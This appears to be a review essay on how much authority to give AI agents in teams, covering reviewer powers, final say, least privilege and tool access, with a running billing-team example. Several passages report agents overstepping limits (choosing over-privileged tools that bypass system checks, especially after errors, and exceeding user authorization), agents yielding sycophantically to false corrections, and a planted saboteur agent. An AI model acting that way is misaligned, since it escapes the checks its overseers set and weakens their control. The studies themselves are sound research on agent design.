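The term *t* is a flat value for any known threat, normally 1.2, and *g* is the weight on the particular intruder's features, normally 1. The priority *p* is 0.5, 1 or 2, and *u* ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how urgent the intruder is and whether the defender can catch it in time. The multiplier *m* is fixed at 1 under low authority.

If *u* is 0.8, the pursuit is worth 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 at medium priority and 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 at low priority. Holding a station is worth at most 0.55 under the normal weights, so a model with low authority can lower the value of pursuing an intruder but can't make its defender ignore the intruder. A model with high authority can do that by setting *m* to 0.

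High authority raised the low-cost model's breach rate from 15% to 53%, an increase of 38 points (95% confidence interval 30 to 45). The auction team now did worse than both the commander and independent teams, so letting the model set its own weights harmed performance more than removing the auction did.

Once the low-cost model had information about an intruder, it typically raised the flat threat value to 1.5 and cut the weights on watching and scouting below any of the preset levels. Intruders then went unseen 53% of the time instead of 41%. This may explain many of the extra breaches, although Ullah and colleagues did not test it separately. With four intruders and a perfect network, the model set only about 2% of its multipliers to zero, its most drastic option, so most of the harm probably came from poorly chosen weights and not from decisions to ignore an intruder.

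### The same authority with a stronger model

Ullah and colleagues then gave high authority to GPT-6.1 Sol, which they describe as near the frontier. They ran it only on the perfect network with four intruders. The table shows how many episodes had a breach.

| Model in the auction team | Low authority | High authority |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost model | 7 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Stronger model | Not tested | 7 of 30 |

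At high authority, the stronger model did far better than the low-cost one, but it only matched what the low-cost model had achieved by choosing from a menu. With the stronger model, wider authority no longer caused a collapse, but there is no sign that it improved the defence.

Without a result for the stronger model at low authority, we can't tell whether wider authority helped or harmed it. Wider authority would have harmed it if it had let intruders in only 3 times at low authority, and helped if it had let them in 12 times. The tie at 7 is also imprecise, because its confidence interval runs from 24 points better to 24 points worse.

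The two models used the same authority differently. Before seeing any intruder, the stronger model put more weight on watching and scouting than any preset did. Once it had seen one, it kept the flat threat value low and put more weight on how urgent and catchable each intruder was. Intruders went unseen 39% of the time, about the same as under low authority.

How the team was organized also mattered less with the stronger model. As commander, it let intruders in during 8 of 30 such episodes, almost the same number as in the auction team. The low-cost model let them in 14 times as commander and 7 times in the auction team at low authority. Rules that compensate for a weak model's mistakes may therefore add little when a stronger model makes fewer of them.

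The comparison between high and low authority calls for caution, partly because Ullah and colleagues chose it after they had seen some results. High authority also removed some options while adding others, because a cap on the weights ruled out two of the four presets available under low authority. Finally, the simulation paused while a model answered, which took a median of 2.0 seconds for the low-cost model and 5.7 for the stronger one. In a real defence, the intruders would keep moving, and the stronger model could lose its advantage because it is slower.

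*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) supports this with a related experiment that used two compressed open-weight models (models that anyone can download) as reviewers. Changing how much authority a reviewer had changed the final outcome even when its judgements stayed the same. Changing how the options were presented also affected the judgements themselves, and this effect differed between the two models.

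### When the menu lacks the right option

Low authority can also prevent a correct choice. In a further test, Ullah and colleagues added a bird and two civilian drones to each episode and gave the models a picture of every object. A defender that hits a harmless object is lost, so the right decision is to ignore harmless objects. At low authority, the model can only mark a bird as low priority, and pursuing it still has a value of at least 1.2.

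Misjudgement was the bigger problem. The low-cost model at low authority marked birds as low priority in 80% of its answers but civilian drones in only 12%. Over five episodes, it lost four defenders to civilian drones and none to birds. At high authority, it could have ignored the civilian drones but did so in only 3% of its answers. The stronger model ignored every bird and 91% of the civilian drones, lost no defenders to either, and destroyed all 20 intruders.

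The power to ignore objects became dangerous when the stronger model misidentified them. Ullah and colleagues replaced the intruders' pictures with photographs of drones built from preserved birds. The stronger model then ignored intruders in 59% of its answers, up from 1%, and destroyed only 4 of 20. A one-sentence warning in its instructions that some intruders might be disguised as birds reduced the 59% to zero and raised the number destroyed to 14. Low authority would have stopped the model from ignoring the intruders completely, but it gave little protection by itself, since the low-cost model at low authority also destroyed only 4.

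Ullah and colleagues recommend giving models an explicit option to ignore an object, which is much less authority than the right to set every weight. In the billing team, a release agent that can only choose between installing a version now and installing it tonight also needs the option not to install it at all, but it doesn't need the right to rewrite the release rules.

### Letting agents choose their own roles

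In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) studied a different decision right, the right to choose one's own role in a team. The tasks were artificial business problems, such as planning a change to a company's security system. Another AI model scored each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the total divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

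Dochkina compared four main arrangements. The first results column comes from a pilot with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The second comes from teams of 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had somewhat different tasks and a different judge.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the roles | What agents know when they start | Pilot | Larger teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent | Their assignment | 0.640 | 0.767 |
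| Fixed order | Each agent | The finished work of agents before them | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Announced intentions | Each agent | The roles that others intend to take | 0.510 | Not reported |
| Full autonomy | Each agent | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 | Not reported |

Agents that worked in a fixed order but chose their own roles outperformed agents under a coordinator by 14% in the larger teams, and fully autonomous agents by 44% in the pilot. Dochkina concludes that agents do best with a little structure and a free choice of role.

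Agents chose their own roles in both arrangements, so the 44% does not measure the effect of authority over roles. The two arrangements differed in that agents in a fixed order could read what others had already done, while fully autonomous agents all decided at once and often duplicated roles. The 14% is also hard to interpret, because the coordinator's workers did their parts at the same time and so couldn't build on each other's results. An experiment could isolate the effect of choosing a role by keeping the fixed order and having a coordinator assign the roles.

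### Is there a capability threshold?

Dochkina also claims that agents benefit from organising themselves only if their model is capable enough, and that weaker models do better with fixed roles. The main evidence comes from teams of eight agents that either chose their own roles or had fixed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles, a gain of 3.5% from free choice. GLM-5, an openly available model, scored 0.519 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles, a loss of 9.6%. On the judge's 16-point total, the gain is about a third of a point and the loss is just under one point. Dochkina reports no statistical test of either difference.

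Results from two models can't show where a threshold lies, or that there is one. Both also scored the same with fixed roles, so this test gives no reason to call GLM-5 the weaker model. The ranking is even less clear in the paper's other results. In teams of 32 agents with a fixed structure, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.689.

GLM-5 also benefited from choosing its own roles when its agents worked in a fixed order. With 16 agents, it scored 12.2% higher this way than with a coordinator, and the small model in the pilot gained 13%. These results suggest that some models need a good procedure to benefit from choosing their own roles. They don't support denying that choice to every model below some level of ability.

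Dochkina suggests that agents need three capabilities to organise themselves: judging their own competence, reasoning through several steps and following instructions precisely. The paper measures only the first, by how often agents chose to sit out a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 8.6% of the time, and GLM-5 0.8%. But this rate doesn't show whether an agent sat out the right tasks, and Dochkina also states that models below the capability threshold sit out too often. The study is a preprint by a single author, and no human judged the solutions.

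A threshold can also run in the opposite direction. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives one for agents that discuss a question and may change their answers. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *r*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *w*. Discussion then lowers accuracy if the share of right answers at the start is above

*r*/(*r* + *w*).

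With *r* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.1, the limit is 75%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66% after one round, and agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. A more capable model probably also abandons correct answers less often, which lowers *w* and raises the limit. Any threshold therefore depends on both how often the agents are right alone and how they influence one another. The 45% figure from Kim and colleagues is the level above which extra agents stop helping, not a minimum ability for holding authority.

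Extra computing can also make teamwork appear to require a minimum level of capability. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times. When a study finds that only strong models gain from teamwork, the gain may therefore come from the extra attempts.

### When agents call for help

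An agent with wide authority may have to decide when to involve others. *Tool-RoCo* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated robots that had to place a cup and a mug, pack groceries or sort cubes. In the arrangement with the most autonomy, one robot starts alone and can activate or release the others with the same kind of command it uses to pick up an object.

Only GPT-5 completed any task in this arrangement. It placed the cup and the mug and packed the groceries, but failed to sort the cubes. GPT-4.1 failed all three tasks, although it completed all three when one model directed every robot. This resembles the interaction between capability and authority in the perimeter experiment, but GPT-4.1 may have failed because it had less information. The directing model had a view of everything, while each robot in this arrangement had information only about its own surroundings.

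GPT-5 failed all three tasks when every robot was active from the start and ran on its own copy of the model. Being able to choose when to bring in partners may therefore have helped GPT-5. The evidence is thin because Zhang and colleagues ran only five episodes per task and reported whether a team succeeded, not how often.

In experiments where models could activate or release robots, only about 7% of commands did so, and 96% of those were activations. The low share is weak support for Zhang and colleagues' inference that agents rarely ask for help, because a robot that needs two partners has to activate each only once, which would be 5% of 40 commands. It is more revealing that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, when they started alone, never activated a partner to pack the groceries, a job designed for two robots on opposite sides of a table.

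None of the models released a partner robot in the most autonomous arrangement. This matters less for success than for computing time, which every active robot keeps using. A company that lets a planning agent start extra coding agents may need a rule for shutting them down when they finish.

### Which abilities seem to matter

At a minimum, agents must be able to follow the team's procedure. In the most autonomous arrangement of the robot experiment, GPT-4o-mini named a valid command only about 2% of the time, compared with 81% to 88% for GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini's failure is therefore weak evidence about its judgement, since it could hardly have carried out a good decision. GLM-5's gain under a fixed order also suggests that a clear procedure can help an agent use its freedom.

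An agent also needs to recognise when it is likely to fail. In *MetaCogAgent* (2026), agents estimate their competence before accepting a task. Replacing these estimates with a fixed confidence level lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. The estimates were least reliable on hard tasks, where they mattered most, with an average gap of 13 points between confidence and actual success, compared with 5 on easy tasks. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for an agent that can hand its work to a stronger model partway through. Accurate self-assessment limits the harm from bad handovers, and the worst case is an agent that is wrong but confident, because it has no reason to hand over.

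This ability doesn't automatically come with a stronger model. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not act. Across 17 leading models, scores had little relation to general task-solving ability, and the best model scored only 59.5%. Agents also differ in how readily they consult the user. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which covers 24 combinations of models and supporting software, agents that asked the user more questions before finishing exceeded their authority less often (correlation −0.57), though this does not show that asking was the cause.

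In the perimeter experiment, the low-cost model weighed trade-offs badly, chasing known intruders and neglecting the search for new ones. Here too, a stronger model may do worse in some situations. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how agents respond when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. Claude Sonnet used the evidence to resist the accusation in 86% of cases, while Claude Opus, a higher-tier model from the same company, did so in 76%. In one case, an agent had set a limit of 64 connections because measured demand was near 60. A teammate insisted that a policy document, which nobody could produce, set the limit at eight. Sonnet treated the missing document as a reason to wait, but Opus accepted the teammate's word.

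A capable agent's knowledge may also go to waste if the team gives its opinion no more weight than anyone else's. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found that self-organizing AI teams did worse than their best member, by up to 41.1% on machine-learning tests. This happened even when the researchers told the agents who the expert was. The teams' main difficulty was using the expert's knowledge, not finding the expert. Jensen and Meckling's remedy would be to let the expert decide, though the experiment does not show that this would close the gap.

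General ability is also a poor guide to which agent should hold which role. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a study of teams with separate planners and executors, combining different models raised accuracy by up to 44% when each had the role it was better at. Swapping the roles of the same pair could lower accuracy by 36%. So before letting a coder merge its own repairs, the engineer would learn more from testing it on past merges, including some it should have refused, than from its model's rank on a general benchmark.

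## Should one agent be able to reject or overrule another's work?

If a coder may not merge its own repairs, another agent has to review them, and the engineer must decide what the reviewer can do when it disagrees. The coder can ignore a reviewer that may only comment. A reviewer with blocking authority can stop the merge, but the coder still chooses the remedy. One with loop-back authority can reject the work and require the coder to revise it. One with the final say can replace the coder's version with its own.

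### An experiment with 43 pairs of reports

Software for coordinating AI agents often gives loop-back authority to a manager agent by default. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested whether this improves business reports. A flat team and a hierarchical team each wrote one report on each of 43 gaming laptops sold on Amazon. Each report described the laptop's specifications, used customer reviews to explain its faults, and recommended improvements.

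Both teams had the same five roles. A researcher collected the specifications and reviews, an analyst looked for patterns, a writer produced the report, and a critic checked it, partly with a tool that compared the report's claims with the stored data. A manager passed the work from one agent to the next. For each laptop, Agachan and colleagues randomly assigned five leading models to the roles and used the same assignment for both reports, so neither team had better models.

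The flat team's manager could only comment on work, while the hierarchical team's manager could return it up to twice with instructions on what to fix. Workers faced no penalty for ignoring those instructions. The same five models then scored every finished report from 1 to 5.

| Average per report | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Writing clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 |
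| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The flat teams scored higher on utility (*d* = 0.42) and clarity (*d* = 0.34), where *d* is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Both effects are modest, each less than a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The difference in utility came mostly from strategic depth, or how well a report connected the laptop's faults to their effect on the business. The difference in clarity came from conciseness. Giving the manager the right to force revisions thus raised token use by 51.5% without improving any measure of quality.

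### What the writer did when told to revise

The hierarchical writers' first drafts were similar to the flat teams' reports in length, variety of vocabulary and number of hedging words, such as "may" and "could". In the 31 runs where the writer revised its report, hedging words rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 1,000 words, and the report grew by 38 words on average. Little else changed. About 88% of a typical revised draft came straight from the previous one, and none of the 34 revisions was a substantial rewrite.

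Agachan and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to accept corrections whether or not they are right. The writer followed the order without reconsidering its analysis, so the argument stayed the same but sounded less certain. A coder might similarly respond to criticism of a tax calculation by adding a warning message without changing the calculation.

The evidence for this kind of compliance is fairly good, because it compares successive drafts by the same model on the same laptop. The evidence that it made the reports worse is weaker, because the judges scored only the finished reports and not the first drafts. The added hedging also amounts to only about two words in a thousand-word report. Some of it may have been justified, because the critic's tool could label a claim as unverified. Changing "the hinge fails" to "the hinge may fail" is then a sensible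 correction, but a count of hedging words can't distinguish such corrections from evasion.

In the hierarchical teams, clarity scores were about 0.14 points lower for each time the manager sent work back. The difference shrinks to 0.07 points without the three runs in which the manager tried to send work back a third time. The managers chose what to return, so the drafts may have already been weak before any revisions. In the 11 runs where the manager returned nothing, the hierarchical teams' reports scored slightly higher than the flat teams' reports, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

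### Was the problem authority or revision?

The teams differed in several ways, though Agachan and colleagues describe them as differing in a single link. The hierarchical team's manager read all the work so far and followed a guide on what to look for, while the flat team's manager read only the latest output and passed it along in a fixed order.

More importantly, the flat team's critic read the report last, and the writer never revised it. The experiment therefore compares an unrevised draft with one that the writer may have been ordered to revise. The writer might have hedged just as much after non-binding advice. To find out, researchers would need a third kind of team, in which the writer sees the criticism and decides whether to revise.

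The scores are also uncertain. Agreement among the five judges was low, at 0.22 to 0.30 for utility and 0.08 to 0.17 for clarity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some judges were stricter than others, which explains part of the disagreement but matters less when each judge compares two reports on the same laptop. All five judges favoured the flat teams on utility, and that result holds whichever judge is left out. The clarity result becomes statistically insignificant if any one of three of the judges is left out.

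The judges may also share biases that people don't have, such as favoring confident prose. Two people compared the reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written them. Excluding ties, one preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 cases and the other in 7 of 19, for a total of 21 of 39. This check is too small to confirm or refute the judges' scores. The experiment also covers just one kind of task, and Agachan and colleagues do not extend their advice to writing code.

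### Two studies with opposite results

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, also found that flat teams did better than hierarchical ones. In the flat teams, three, five or seven agents answered a question separately, discussed it and then voted. In the hierarchical teams, a leader told the others how to approach the question, read their answers and made the final decision, even against the majority. The larger hierarchical teams also had two managers between the leader and the other agents.

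The experiments used four small open models on questions about common sense, strategy, social situations and hate speech. The flat teams were more accurate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. With Alibaba's Qwen model, for example, the flat teams answered 85% of the common-sense questions correctly and the hierarchical teams answered 75%.

The size of the advantage is unclear because two sets of figures in the paper disagree. On the social questions, the average gap is 9.5 percentage points when calculated from the accuracy scores, but only 0.9 in the statistical test, where it was not significant. The gaps were statistically significant only for common sense and strategy.

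Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, reached the opposite conclusion with a layered team organised like a company. Three executive agents plan the work and decide how much review it needs. A drafter writes an answer, and a reviewer may ask for changes. Another agent then puts the answer into its final form, and a compliance officer checks only its format. In the flat version, all the agents except the compliance officer work as peers in one shared discussion. The table shows the flat team's score first and the layered team's second.

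| Test | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (combining facts from several texts) | 50.3 → 69.0 | 48.4 → 57.6 | 14.6 → 32.6 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 62.5 → 64.8 | 69.0 → 59.5 | 37.4 → 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 28.8 → 63.4 | 31.1 → 63.1 | 28.2 → 44.8 |

The layered teams scored higher in seven of the nine cases and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens in all nine. In Agachan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the team with more authority cost more. Flat teams can be cheap or expensive to run, depending on how they work. One of the two flat teams passed a report down a line once, while the other held a discussion among seven agents for up to three rounds.

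Some of the layered teams' gain may have little to do with authority. MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 use the F1 score, which is higher when an answer contains the right words and lower when it adds others. If the right answer is "Paris", the reply "It is Paris" contains the correct word but adds two more, so it scores 0.5. An agent that trims every answer to the required form can raise this score without improving the team's reasoning.

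The layered teams also declined more of the SQuAD 2.0 questions that can't be answered from the passage, where declining is the correct response. In their standard setting, they declined between 19% and 37% of these questions, while the flat teams declined at most 3%. About a third of the questions in the full dataset are unanswerable, and at that share the extra refusals would account for about 12 of the 32 points that GPT-OSS-120B gained. The layered design helped here, but Wang and colleagues changed the planning, the discussion, the review and the final step together, so their results can't show which change produced the benefit.

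### Does a reviewer need something to check against?

Agachan and colleagues suggest that a manager with loop-back authority helps when it can verify the work and does harm when it can only give an opinion. The following calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose that a share *q* of drafts are faulty. The reviewer rejects a faulty draft with probability *h* and a good one with probability *f*. A revision repairs a faulty draft with probability *r* and spoils a good one with probability *w*. Review then changes the share of good drafts by

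*qhr* − (1 − *q*)*fw*.

Take 100 repairs to the billing program, 20 of them faulty. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Basis for rejecting a repair | *h* | *f* | *r* | *w* | Good repairs after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failed test | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 91 |
| The reviewer's opinion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 72 |

A test separates good repairs from faulty ones more reliably than a reviewer's opinion does, and a failed test shows the coder what to fix. An opinion is often too vague to act on, so the coder is more likely to make a change for its own sake. Review, like discussion among agents, can do more harm than good when nearly every draft is already right.

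Agachan and colleagues' own experiment doesn't test this explanation. Managers could verify the specifications most easily, but 85 of the 86 reports gave all of them correctly, so there were almost no errors for a check to catch. The managers could also see what the critic's tool had found. Some of their demands may therefore have rested on a failed check and others on opinion, but the results don't separate the two.

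Their argument that the explanation also reconciles the other two studies does not fit the details. They say hierarchy did well on short answers that are easy to check and badly on open-ended or social questions. But all four of Muralidharan and colleagues' tasks have an answer key, and the significant losses from hierarchy were on common sense and strategy, not on the social tasks.

A narrower claim fits the results better: the power to reject work helps when the reviewer has evidence to check it against. An answer key doesn't count, because researchers use it for scoring and the agents never see it. In SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue the reviewer can check the text, whereas the leader in a common-sense quiz has only its own judgement. Kim and colleagues' finding that an orchestrator's checks reduce contradictions also fits, since a contradiction is visible in the work itself. But the agents in MuSR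 can also read the whole story, and the layered team still did worse there with two of the three models.

Another possible explanation is the answer format. Muralidharan and colleagues' questions, like those in MuSR, are multiple-choice. Wang and colleagues report that their layered design also gains less on multiple-choice tests, perhaps because the extra layers have less to improve. Either explanation could be right. An experiment to decide between them would keep the team and its right to reject the same, and vary only whether a failed check or the manager's judgement triggers a revision. Agachan and colleagues propose such a test. Until someone runs it, the case for tying rejection to a check rests mostly on the reasoning above.

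### Who should have the final say?

A team also needs a way to settle disagreements that no test can resolve. Pappu and colleagues studied teams in which no single agent could decide for the group. Four agents each answered a question privately, then discussed it for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each agent then gave a final answer, and the majority decided. An expert therefore had one vote in four, even when the researchers told everyone who the expert was.

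The loss of up to 41.1% mentioned earlier is relative to an ideal team that always uses the right answer if any member has it, not to the team's best single model. It also comes from teams that did not know who the expert was. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each test.

| Test | Best single model | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | Ideal team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
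| MMLU Pro (professional and academic knowledge) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Teams that did not know which agent was the expert did slightly worse than the best single model on four tests and much worse on the fifth. When teams did know, they beat the best single model on four of the five. A company could rarely give its agents this help, because the researchers identified the best agent for each question after seeing all the agents' answers. Even with this help, the teams scored only 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, when they would have scored 47.5% by always following the agent they were told was best.

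Pappu and colleagues also had teams of four agents rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon. One of the four agents received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The error is the total number of places by which the items differ from their positions in NASA's ranking. The expert alone had an error of about 15, while a team that knew who the expert was had an error of about 25. When all four agents received the expert information, the team's error was about 16, which suggests that discussion itself did little harm and that the error rose because informed and uninformed agents had to agree.

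The transcripts suggest why. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another agent responded by proposing a compromise. Teams whose members proposed more compromises had larger losses (correlation 0.55), and teams whose members deferred to the expert had smaller ones (−0.44). Teams also did worse when their experts made concessions. These are correlations, and the agents ran on older, inexpensive models. Still, like the writer that softened its report when the manager objected, the agents that compromised moved partway towards another's view without establishing which view was right.

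Both groups of researchers suspect that this comes from training models to be agreeable, but neither tested models without such training. Instructions help only partly. An automated search for a better instruction found one that told the agents to copy the expert exactly. This reduced the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert alone had an error of only 13.6. If a company instead lets the expert decide, in line with Jensen and Meckling's argument, it should probably have the expert commit to an answer before the discussion, or the other agents may talk the expert into a compromise.

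One benefit of compromise is that it may limit the damage a bad agent can do. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result hardly got worse. They suggest that the other agents diluted the saboteur's view just as they dilute an expert's. A team that always follows one agent has no such protection if that agent is faulty or hijacked.

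Whether one agent should have the final say therefore depends on how much more it knows than the others. Suppose three agents make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time. A majority vote is right 78% of the time, so a leader that overrules the vote with its own answer lowers the team's accuracy. Now suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. The vote is right 79% of the time, so the team would do better to follow the expert. The leaders in Muralidharan and colleagues' study resembled the first case, because they ran on the same model as the agents they overruled and had no special information.

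### Rules for the billing team

None of these experiments tested an agent that could block work but not direct the revision, and none involved repairing software. The following rules are therefore untested inferences from the results.

| Reviewer's objection | Reviewer's right | If the coder disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Tester: the repair fails a named test | Block the merge | Engineer decides whether the test is wrong |
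| Tester: the repair looks risky, but every test passes | Comment, or write a new test | Coder decides, unless the new test fails |
| Planner: the repair leaves out a fault on the engineer's list | Block the merge until the coder covers it | Engineer decides |
| Planner: the style is clumsy | Comment | Coder decides |

When the tester blocks a merge, it should attach the failing case, such as an invoice on which the program charges $21 in tax instead of $19. The coder then knows what is wrong and can still choose the repair, which it probably understands better than the tester does. The test result decides whether the merge is blocked, regardless of whether the tester dislikes the code or how well the coder argues.

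The planner may say that a function is too long, but it can't require a rewrite. If the engineer cares about a style rule, a program can check it, and a failed check can block a merge like any other failed test.

Some disagreements will remain, such as whether old invoices should keep their unusual rounding rule. If one coder has spent hours studying those invoices, the engineer should let that coder decide instead of asking all five agents to vote. If no agent knows more than the others, it is better to have them answer separately and then vote.

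The engineer should also limit how many times a repair can go back, perhaps to two, and keep every version. The tester can then run the same tests on the first and revised versions, and the team can keep the first if the revision only adds warnings and comments.

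## How wide should an agent's permission to act be?

The tester's right to block a merge has little effect if the software lets the coder merge anyway, so the engineer has to set permissions as well as decision rights. The usual starting point is least privilege, which means granting only the access that a job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under it, a coder that repairs the tax calculation gets write access to the file containing that calculation but no password for the customer database, so its mistakes can do less damage.

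*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what details the agent may fill in, how much data the tool returns, and what access the agent may pass on. An agent with the right tool can still have too much freedom. For example, the release agent's installation command might accept any machine in the company as its target.

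An agent with narrow permissions must stop, ask or find another route when it needs access it lacks. Suppose the tester needs customer records in 2% of its tasks, and each request takes $50 of the engineer's time. Suppose also that each task in which the tester has access carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak that would cost $100,000. Permanent access then has an expected cost of $10 per task, while access on request costs 0.02 × ($50 + $10), or $1.20. Permanent access becomes cheaper once the tester needs the records in more than one task in six. These numbers are invented, and a company rarely knows the chance of a leak, but it can count how often the tester requests access.

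### What stricter limits cost coding agents

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this downside for 12 coding agents, each consisting of a model and the software that runs it. The agents attempted the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 under three policies. Under the open policy, they had administrator rights, could reach any internet address and could write to any file. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the agents to approved addresses and made most files read-only. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they discovered each one when a command failed.

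Under the strictest policy, the success rates of all 12 agents fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The table shows two agents that the policy affected differently, with the cost of running all 89 tasks once.

| Policy | GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 71.9%, $13 | 82.0%, $46 |
| No administrator rights | 56.6%, $14 | 73.0%, $82 |
| Strictest | 53.9%, $15 | 74.9%, $123 |

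Luna lost a quarter of its successes but hardly spent more, while Grok lost fewer but spent more than two and a half times as much. Removing administrator rights caused most of the lost success for both agents. The network and file limits lowered Luna's success rate by only another 2.7 points. Grok did slightly better with them, probably by chance, since each agent tried each task only three times under each policy.

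Some of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks require an action that the strictest policy forbids. An agent that had solved all seven under the open policy would lose 7.9 points even if the limits never hindered it on other tasks. Faulty scoring on two other tasks accounts for at most about one more point. In most of the remaining failures, the agent ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution. Agents seldom failed because they stopped early. Agents that knew the limits beforehand might waste less time on forbidden approaches, but Davidovich and colleagues did not test this.

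They also did not measure harm, so their results show the drawbacks of strict limits but not how much harm those limits prevent. Security studies often leave out the drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that they report wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks prevented.

### Do more tools make an agent better?

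Giving an agent fewer tools can make it more accurate, apart from any gain in safety. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific work on natural hazards and earth systems, an agent scored 9.8 points lower with 170 tools than with six general ones, and used 19% more tokens. Many of the added tools did similar analyses with different units or assumptions, and the agent sometimes treated their results as if they were comparable. The score did not fall steadily as tools were added, so the number of tools alone doesn't explain the loss.

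Tool descriptions also take up space in the model's input. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the descriptions of 120 networking tools filled more than 166,000 tokens for some models, and one model took over 100 seconds to respond. As descriptions filled more of the input, the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

When an agent has a very long list of tools, the main difficulty is finding the right one. In *JTPRO* (2026), when the list grew from 500 to 1,000 tools, agents did worse mainly because they chose the wrong tool, even where they still filled in the details well for tools they had chosen correctly. *ToolSearcher* (2026) compared several ways for a small model to search libraries of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tools, and every method became less accurate as the library grew. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), going from 100 to 500 scientific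 tools did not consistently help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

*From REST to MCP* (2025) cites earlier work in which the size of this effect ranged from a 7% loss to an 85% loss. The similarity of the tools probably explains part of this range, since *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites evidence that adding similar tools also lowers accuracy. The engineer may therefore gain more by removing near-duplicates from the tester's list than by aiming for a particular number of tools.

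An agent with a short list of tools can still have wide permission to act. One of the six tools in *EarthVerse* ran any Python program the agent wrote, which could let an agent do more than a hundred specialised tools would. To narrow what the tester can do, the engineer has to restrict what such a general tool can access.

### Granted authority and exercised authority

A permission list shows what an agent could do, but the agent may use much less of it, or more than the task needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could each complete it, but three had more power than necessary. For instance, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the employee database, bypassing the system's checks. The first call to each ordinary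 tool failed with a temporary error.

Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks when there was still an ordinary one they hadn't tried. Failures made this more likely. GPT-5.2, for example, started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its needless use of powerful tools. In one Qwen model, it raised the refusal rate from 22% to 86%, but needless use of powerful tools also rose, from 50% to 61%. Training aimed at the choice of tool worked better. It cut needless use in another model, Qwen3-8B, from 65% to 27% and hardly changed its scores in mathematics and general knowledge.

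In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models and also counted how many the agents completed. They tested labels showing each tool's level of privilege, an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and retry after an error, and the two together. The table gives the share of tasks completed, then the share in which the agent used a powerful tool at any point.

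| Model | No label or instruction | Label and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.0%, 77.2% | 90.4%, 39.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.8%, 87.3% | 87.7%, 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 66.7%, 62.9% | 82.0%, 51.3% |
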